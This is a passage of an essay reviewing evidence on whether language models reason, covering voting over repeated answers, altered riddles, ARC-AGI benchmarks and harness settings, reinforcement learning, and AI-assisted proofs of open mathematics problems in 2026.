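pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a single answer is wrong once in 100 moves. Requiring a four-vote lead reduces this to about once in 96 million moves, and the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake is then about 99%.

Fairly small models could do this without writing out their reasoning. The researchers had divided the task into steps beforehand, so the experiment tested whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could make one. But the models in Apple's experiment had also failed at carrying out a plan, since giving them the method made no difference. Meyerson and colleagues showed that models don't fail at this because they are unable to make the individual moves.

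Newer models also get further without such help, though unevenly. Utsho and colleagues tested six reasoning models on nine kinds of puzzle at several levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level. GPT-5 Pro failed there, but it was far ahead on logic puzzles that involve finding true-or-false values to satisfy a list of conditions. Its score on those was still perfect at the sixth level. If the models relied on a single general ability to follow rules, their results would probably be more even.

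Marcus conceded that many people also fail with eight discs, which weakens the Apple paper's argument. But he argued that people fail because their memory is limited, while a computer has gigabytes of it, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That goal is sensible, but it sets a higher standard than human-level intelligence, so a system that falls short of it may still reason as well as a person.

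### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave the same altered riddles to models and people. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words of each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is the next day, so the riddle no longer needs a trick answer.

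Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 adults answered six questions each.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In about nine out of ten of the model's errors on the altered riddles, its answer relied on a trick that wasn't there. People tended to make the opposite mistake and take the original riddles too literally.

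The researchers also checked for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking for the rest. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that models were relying on remembered riddles. Several of the nine models tested date from 2026.

The results don't show that memorizing a riddle forces a model to fail the altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini solved 86% of the altered ones and Claude only 35%. Both are language models that learned from enormous amounts of text, so that alone can't explain the failure.

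The conditions also favoured quick answers, since Fascendini and colleagues didn't turn on any model's extended reasoning and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The comparison with people is uneven too, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, while the models had been trained on many of them. People also get questions wrong when they think they know them. In a 1981 experiment, many people who knew that the ark was Noah's still answered "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it.

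### People match patterns too

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) looked for such errors in everyday reasoning. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes with a missing word and two possible answers. For example, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either "warmer" or "colder". The right answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove, but both people and models often chose "warmer".

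Details that should be irrelevant made a large difference. When the scene was about coffee, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder. When it was about stew, fewer than 1% did. People were also better at working out directions relative to a distant city than relative to a painting. Gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers were most like people's, tended to do worse on the same types of question as people did, with a correlation of 0.89 across types.

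Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors. In a second experiment with 70 people, a wrong answer to a question raised the odds of a wrong answer the next time by a factor of 3.84, and some people gave reasons for their mistakes. Some of these mistakes may be sensible readings of the question. Someone who hears about a stew and a stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, since speakers don't usually mention a stove for no reason. The kiwi problem and the altered riddles also break the expectation that every detail is relevant.

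The researchers also looked inside the models and found attention heads that responded mainly to the objects in a scene, such as a painting or a mountain, and others that responded mainly to abstract relations, such as "north of". Switching off the object heads made a model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. So the models did represent abstract relations, but their resemblance to people depended on their sensitivity to particular objects.

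This supports the mechanism claim for these models on these questions. The evidence for people is weaker, because Studdiford and Lupyan could compare only people's answers, and different internal processes can lead to the same errors. They also accept that people can form abstract models of a situation, and can reflect and notice a mistake.

Still, if getting the coffee question right and the stew question wrong proves that a model doesn't reason, it proves the same about most people. Sensitivity to surface form therefore can't by itself distinguish machines from people. The most accurate models were less sensitive to it than people. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the questions right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, compared with 71% for people, and both models made fewer of the typical human mistakes.

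### Unreliable or unable

A wrong answer to an altered question shows that a model didn't use an ability on that occasion. To show that the model lacks the ability, researchers would have to find that it also fails when the question is clear, it has time to work, and any help it gets doesn't give away the answer. Most of these failures don't meet that standard. For example, models can infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact is in the prompt, and they can make every move in a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle when they take the moves one at a time.

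The failures do support the claim that models can be unreliable. A model can score well on familiar questions and much worse on questions that look almost the same, and its average score doesn't show which questions it will get wrong. For someone who wants to use a model without checking its work, this unreliability may matter as much as a missing ability.

Voting over repeated answers removes occasional slips, but only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Suppose a model has a 35% chance of solving an altered riddle, and its wrong answers all give the same trick as the solution. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the formula gives the right answer only a 14% chance of winning. Voting makes this model less accurate because its mistakes all come from the same familiar pattern.

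## Whether models can master unfamiliar tasks

Altered riddles and longer puzzles are still variations on familiar tasks. François Chollet designed tests in which every task follows a new rule, which made it possible to check the claim that AI works only close to its training data. Language models did very badly on these tests for five years. Between December 2024 and December 2026, AI systems reached high scores on three successive versions, and researchers now disagree about what those scores mean.

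### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A person who learned to play chess well could have used the same ability to learn many other things, while a chess program may play just as well after millions of practice games and be unable to learn anything else. Chollet argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because experimenters can produce almost any level of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

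A simplified version of the formal definition is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are how much of the solution the system had before it began to learn. Experience is how much relevant information it took in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples do not determine. If the shortest program that fits the examples also solves every new case, the difficulty is 0.

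Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. If one needed 0.4 units of experience and the other needed 4.9, the first scores 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the second scores 0.5/5 = 0.1, although they now perform equally well.

No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate these quantities exactly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that the everyday notion reduces to it. The definition is still a clear guide to designing a test. The tasks should need little prior knowledge and come with few examples, and nobody should be able to practise the exact tasks beforehand.

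### A puzzle in coloured squares

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually shows three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) discusses one of the simplest tasks. Each input is a three-by-three grid, black except for one grey square in every row. In the output, each row has a single colour, which is red if the grey square was on the left, yellow if it was in the middle and green if it was on the right. So if the grey squares in a new grid are on the right, left and middle, the answer is a green row, a red row and a yellow row.

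Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering one doesn't help much with the next. The puzzles rely on what Chollet calls core knowledge, which children acquire very early, such as the idea that objects persist, simple geometry and counting. Solving them requires no language or facts about the world. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

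### From zero to 91%

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Such a small gain, despite enormous growth in the models, was good evidence for Chollet's view that more data and bigger networks don't by themselves enable models to handle new tasks. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% without a language model, by searching through combinations of handwritten operations.

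Two methods then raised scores. Test-time training, in which a system briefly adjusts its weights on a puzzle's examples before answering it, reached 53.5% on the private puzzles in 2024. The second method was written-out reasoning, used by OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% within the test's $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet called this a "step-function increase" in capability and said it showed an ability to adapt that earlier GPT models had never shown.

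*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a report by the organisation that now runs the tests, adds that even the newest language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 if they answered without such reasoning. The range claim therefore describes a model's immediate answers better than what the same kind of model can do with time to reason.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first version, but its puzzles take more steps to solve. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, up from 30. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%.

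CompressARC, a very small neural network with 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, solves 20% of the puzzles in an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. It starts from random weights for each puzzle and spends about 20 minutes searching for the puzzle's shortest description. Its designers built in useful assumptions, such as treating all colours alike, which count as priors in Chollet's formula. But the network still learns a rule from a few examples, which critics often say neural networks can't do.

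Results from small systems also raise doubts about what the ARC tests measure. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that has no neural network and needs about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. Nobody would call that program generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same concern, that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. A low score was good evidence that a system lacked an ability, because people find the puzzles easy, but a high score is weaker evidence that a system has that ability in general.

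### How much is practice?

The private puzzles have never been on the web, so a model can't have memorised their answers, but it may have been trained on thousands of similar ones. Chollet and Knoop's team call this knowledge-dependent overfitting, and they found a sign of it when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt showed the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC's colour code does.

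This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, but not that it included enough to explain the model's score, since the colour code appears wherever people discuss the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues accept that they can't measure the size of the effect or tell whether companies trained on such puzzles deliberately.

A company could easily train a model for these puzzles deliberately. It could have the model write new puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. Any new puzzle would then probably be close to one the model had trained on. The winners of the 2025 competition openly relied on large numbers of computer-generated puzzles.

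Beger's team looked more directly for the effects of shallow learning by testing whether five models from early 2026 could use a puzzle's rule for more than producing the right output grid. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge which new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The three commercial models from American companies produced the right output grid for 84% to 89% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. But the five models passed all the extra tests on only 21% to 58% of those puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new ones.

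These figures look worse than they are, because passing five tests in a row is hard. A model that passes each test 88% of the time, independently of the others, passes all five 53% of the time, and one that passes each test half the time passes all five only 3% of the time. The researchers also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort. It is more telling that models often contradicted a rule just after writing a correct program for it. A person who can state the rule about grey squares can nearly always recognise a grid that breaks it. The results look like Freeborn's fractured understanding, in which a system can use a regularity for one purpose but fail to use it for another.

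Chollet and colleagues conclude more broadly that AI reasoning works only in fields that the model's training covers well and where a program can check the answers, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. Their claim about AI is a useful description of where reinforcement learning has worked so far, but the claim about humans is too strong, since people's reasoning also depends on familiar details, as their answers about coffee and stew showed.

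### Games without instructions

Partly because of this overfitting, the ARC Prize Foundation changed the format completely. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. The player can press a few keys or click on a square, but nobody explains what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine mechanics that the player has to discover in earlier ones.

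The designers published 25 games and kept 110 private. They made the private games harder and different from the public ones, so that practice on the public set would help less. They also rejected levels that random key presses would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

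If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the designers limit the credit for using fewer actions than people. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower a model's score.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the private games used to test commercial models, at 0.5%. The Foundation reported that people could solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI later estimated from the official records that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games.

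In May, ARC Prize published an analysis of how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 played, which prompted OpenAI to study a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI reported its findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026). Like ARC Prize, OpenAI's researchers saw a model that seemed slow-witted. It spent a long time on each move and made little progress. They traced much of this to the harness that connected the model to the game.

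### A handicap or a helping hand

The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products. One kept the reasoning from earlier moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

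OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but the Foundation's later tests agree with it. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's next major model under two conditions. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The table shows the best score on the private games under each condition, including later results that Faisal reports.

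| Model | Reported (2026) | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The software around the model, called a harness, may supply the missing intelligence, as some harnesses do. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a version of another game, but in a further game the model scored 0% with or without it. People had put strategies into the harness that suited some games and not others, so they deserve part of the credit for the higher score.

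Preserved reasoning is different, because it contains only what the model worked out. Human testers could remember what they were thinking a moment earlier, and a person who forgot everything after each move except a written note would also play badly. Chollet made much the same distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer.

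A comparison of the two OpenAI models supports this. GPT-5.6 Sol got 38.3% on the easier public games with reasoning preserved and old material summarised. Astra got nearly 100% on the harder private games with much the same settings, so most of the difference must come from the model.

The Standard harness still measures something useful, because a model that takes good notes should be able to do without its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should solve the games under those conditions. Claude Fable 5.2 comes closest, with 81.2%. When its record was preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, so the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, where its main weakness was deciding what to write down.

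### Rules in shorthand

In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it planned to make. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step stood for the colour of a moving part. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and denser.

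The model's notes are relevant to the claim that models hold only surface associations. They contain names for objects, rules for how the objects interact and predictions of each action's effect, which are what a world model has to provide. But the model may not have relied on every rule it wrote. Researchers could test that by changing one rule in the notes and checking whether the model's next moves change to match, as they did with Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

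In a separate experiment, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Astra used these programs to test its own explanations, something Floridi and colleagues had argued language models can't do alone.

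Marcus could fairly count this as support for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs, but the human designers supplied no symbolic rules about mazes or guards. The neural network wrote those rules after playing. Smaller models can work this way too. In mid-2026, the leading open entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition was a small language model from Tufa Labs that treated each game as a programming problem and played it by writing Python. The same team won the final competition with a score of 72.56%.

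### Fewer moves than people

With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had predicted that AI systems would need far more exploration than people even when they learned to finish the games, and it acknowledged that this was wrong. It found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

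The human baseline counts only people who completed the level, which makes it harder to beat, but other features of the comparison favour the model. The testers earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for using fewer moves, and pressing a key to see what happens takes a person less time than thinking it through. Longer thinking did not lower Astra's score.

The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses. Prices tend to fall, so this gap is better evidence of who would currently use Astra to play games than of how well it learns.

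More seriously, the score counts only the experience a player gets within the game, while Chollet's formula also counts priors, the relevant knowledge and abilities a system already had. People have years of experience handling objects and playing games, and Astra has been trained on an enormous amount of text and code and has had an unknown amount of practice on puzzles and games. Limiting the games to core knowledge makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't cancel out preparation that outsiders can't inspect. The results show that Astra learns new games of this kind with very little trial and error, but not how much training made that possible.

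### Are the goalposts moving?

Each time AI systems have mastered one of these tests, the Foundation has released or planned a harder one. AI systems took about five years to master the first and just over five months to master the third. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require creating new ideas instead of applying known ones.

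Complaints about moving goalposts are much older than ARC. Chollet's 2019 paper quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that whenever a computer learned to do something clever, critics would respond, "that's not thinking". Chollet argues that the critics had a point, because skill at chess is a sign of general intelligence in people due to how they acquire it, and it isn't such a sign in a machine that acquires it differently.

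That answer works for chess but less well for ARC, which Chollet designed to measure the ability to acquire skills. Supporters of AI can reasonably ask what would show intelligence if high scores on such a test don't either.

The Foundation answered this objection before the latest results. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when making tasks "easy for regular humans but hard for AI" becomes impossible. By this standard, replacing a beaten test is part of the measurement. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation also said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it later called Astra's result a step forward in generalisation. Because the Foundation announced its rule beforehand and conceded a failed prediction afterwards, it isn't moving the goalposts in the sense that McCorduck complained about.

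The next test, ARC-AGI-4, may be harder to defend on those grounds. Most people can learn a simple game in ten minutes, but few ever produce a really new idea. If the test contains tasks that ordinary people also fail, a low score will show that AI falls short of inventors, not of people in general. It therefore matters whether the designers keep the rule that untrained members of the public must be able to solve every task.

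A search for weaknesses also gives an incomplete picture of what models can do, because it finds the tasks on which people are still ahead and leaves out the many on which models now do better. A system could fail one odd kind of puzzle that any child can solve and still do most of the mental work that adults do.

### What is left of the range claim

The strict range claim predicts that a model will fail at a game whose rules it has never encountered. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are the best available test of this, and several models from different companies now pass it. To defend the strict claim, one would have to suppose that all of these companies trained on games with nearly the same rules as the private ones, even though the companies had never seen the private games and the designers had made those games unlike the published examples.

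A weaker claim is still plausible: models can learn new tasks quickly if training has prepared them for that general kind of task. ARC-AGI-3 games are small, their rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and a level is either completed or not. Reinforcement learning suits problems like these because success is easy to check. Much human work has none of these features. A manager who takes over a failing school has to decide what counts as success, and may wait years to find out whether a change helped.

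The weaker claim is also about learning that doesn't last. When a game ends, Astra keeps nothing it has learned unless the harness saves its notes. A person who plays fifty such games becomes a better player. ARC-AGI-3 scores each game separately, so it doesn't measure whether a model improves from one game to the next.

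## What AI discoveries in mathematics show, and where research still fails

Open problems in mathematics test critics' claim that a system trained on human work will never get beyond what people have found, because no model can copy a proof that nobody has written. Mastering an unfamiliar game doesn't refute that claim, because the model works out rules that the game's designers already knew.

### Learning to beat the teacher

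Game-playing programs went beyond their human examples years ago. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong Go players and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game, played by AlphaGo, startled expert commentators. AlphaGo estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, but its search found that the move was good.

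DeepMind's AlphaZero used no human games at all. David Silver and colleagues described it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). It starts with random weights and the rules of the game. For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability p and predicts the final result as a number v between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). A search then explores hundreds of continuations, guided by these numbers, and gives each move an improved probability π. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, training lowers the loss

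L = (z − v)² − Σ π ln(p)

where z is the actual result of the game and the sum runs over all the moves. Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 10%, and the search raises this to 40%. Training moves the network towards 40%, so the next search starts from a better guess and can find something better still. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

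A system that can find out which of its own attempts succeed isn't limited to the level of human play, but it's not necessarily equally strong in every situation. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to misjudge a large ring of stones. An amateur then learned the method and used it to beat strong Go programs. Such rings are rare in ordinary games, so KataGo had got little practice with them in self-play.

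### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems resembles self-play, but it starts from a language model already trained on a lot of mathematics. The reinforcement learning might create new abilities, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tried to find out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

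pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any given attempt. After reinforcement learning, it always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. With one attempt per problem, training raises the expected score from 5% to 80%. But with 32 attempts per problem, the original model overtakes the trained one, and with 256 it solves practically all ten.

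Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems than their original versions when each had few attempts, but fewer when each had many. Given enough attempts, the original versions also solved nearly every problem that the trained models could. The researchers concluded that the training they studied narrows a model towards solutions it could already produce.

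A weakness of the test is that a model given many attempts can get the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read some of the rare successes and mostly found valid reasoning behind them. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) checked this more systematically in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as a success only if its answer was right and a second language model judged its reasoning to be correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the original on two years of AIME problems at up to 1,024 attempts.

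The length and variety of the training also matter. For *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. But on some mathematics tests, its success rate over many attempts fell, as Yue's team would predict.

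In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues studied one way a model can build new abilities from existing ones. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and taught a model each one separately. After reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, the model could combine more than two. Ordinary next-token training on the same kind of problem did not produce this ability.

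For long problems, there is little practical difference between succeeding rarely and never succeeding. Suppose a proof needs 100 consecutive correct steps. A model that gets each step right 5% of the time can do any single step within a few dozen attempts, but its chance of completing the whole proof in one go is about 1 in 10¹³⁰. If training raises the rate to 99% per step, the chance is 37%. Yue's result is good evidence about where those models' skills came from, but it doesn't limit what a model can achieve by combining them in sequence.

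### Three results from late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), whose title is a joke about Bender's phrase. If each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, we could predict how many primes there are up to n. The hypothesis is that the real count differs from this prediction by roughly √n at most. Up to a million, for example, the prediction is about 78,627 and the real count is 78,498. The difference of 129 is well below √n, which is 1,000.

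On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, from the Lean and Mathlib communities, confirmed that the code compiles and that the theorem it proves matches the statement of the hypothesis experts had already written in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The second check matters because a valid proof of a slightly different statement might not settle the hypothesis. Several independent checking programs also accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proven never to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

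An argument found by an internal Anthropic model solved the invariant subspace problem on December 2. Any square table of complex numbers with at least two rows, used as a rule for moving points around, sends some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, where the rule may keep a larger flat subspace within itself instead of a line. The model's argument shows that this isn't always true by constructing a rule that keeps no subspace within itself except the trivial ones (the origin alone and the whole space). Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), from the checking project Go Check Yourself, reports that the Lean version passed three separate checkers.

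On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the statement that some quantities are easy to define but inherently hard to calculate. One such quantity is the permanent, which resembles the determinant. For a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n table, each has n! terms, but a well-known shortcut computes the determinant in about n³ steps. The proofs show that no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, called this the year's most important result in computational complexity "for now".

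These are the most striking cases, and they may be odd problems that happened to suit AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) instead ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the entire period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Counterexamples, which might need only patient searching and no theory, are a minority of AI's results in two collections of problems. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. VP ≠ VNP is very different from a counterexample, since it rules out every possible shortcut.

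### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, published on November 22, 2026, makes four main points.

Marcus's first point is that AI didn't do this alone. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician who also knows AI well, guided the work for months. Marcus doubts that current AI could have managed without such a person, and adds that AGI wouldn't have needed one. Second, he says the proof isn't obviously useful or innovative. It was said to be 250,000 pages long, and no new techniques or general lessons had come out of it. Third, the work relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built up over years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing like them, and answers in those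 fields are much harder to verify. Fourth, he compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which he describes as an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else. He also says that current AI remains too untrustworthy for many uses and that its profits don't justify the investment.

**Human guidance.** Marcus is right that a human guided the Riemann proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement at length. In it, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and steered Claude to the right version of the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude suggested, for example, chaining together about √X copies of a known construction to study the primes up to X,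 which means about 1,000 copies for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He also admitted that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics involved, so he can't have dictated those parts.

Other results needed much less help. OpenAI told reporters that most of its October results came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. People still chose the problems, wrote the prompts and decided which results to publish. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. It made progress on 9% of them and, going by the figures that Leech and colleagues give, fully solved about 6%. Since these problems had defeated specialists, even a 6% success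 rate shows that the model doesn't always need a mathematician to guide it through a solution.

One of the October results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from this standard procedure and probably took far more computing. Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6 with a technique from OpenAI's release, so the expert guidance that Marcus stresses was partly about how to extend something another AI had just found.

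Alpöge later said that the page count was a joke and put the real length at about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The argument can be made much shorter. A version in 76,000 lines of Lean, less than a two-hundredth of the original, appeared on November 25, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his checks confirmed it.

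The complaint about new techniques is harder to assess, because two days after the release hardly anyone had had time to extract any. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem in the 20th century. That sounds like recombination, but nobody had known how to carry Stepanov's argument over to the whole numbers. The October results are similar. The paper on the weaker Riemann result describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found a favourite trick of his own in two of OpenAI's solutions. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and said that the two problems could hardly be further apart.

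Sauer also repeated an old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply over and over. If so, much of this work only recombines known methods, but so does much human mathematics. There are an enormous number of possible combinations, most of them useless, and mathematicians usually call it a discovery when someone finds one that settles a famous problem. A stronger objection would be that AI never produces new concepts, but there is little evidence on whether it does.

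Lean played a smaller part in finding many of these proofs than Marcus suggests. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's account of an earlier batch. The model found ten solutions for about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, people wrote them up with its help, and the model translated them into Lean only afterwards. In the October batch, 58% of the results had no complete Lean proof when Leech and colleagues counted, so the model must have found those arguments without one.

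Lean did make the results trustworthy. OpenAI withdrew three of the October proofs within days and repaired 14 more. Aaronson observed in November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, but several without one had failed. The developers may well have also used formal proofs in training, where they would provide a very reliable reward. Marcus's broader point, that mathematics has an unusual advantage because people and programs can check it so well, still holds.

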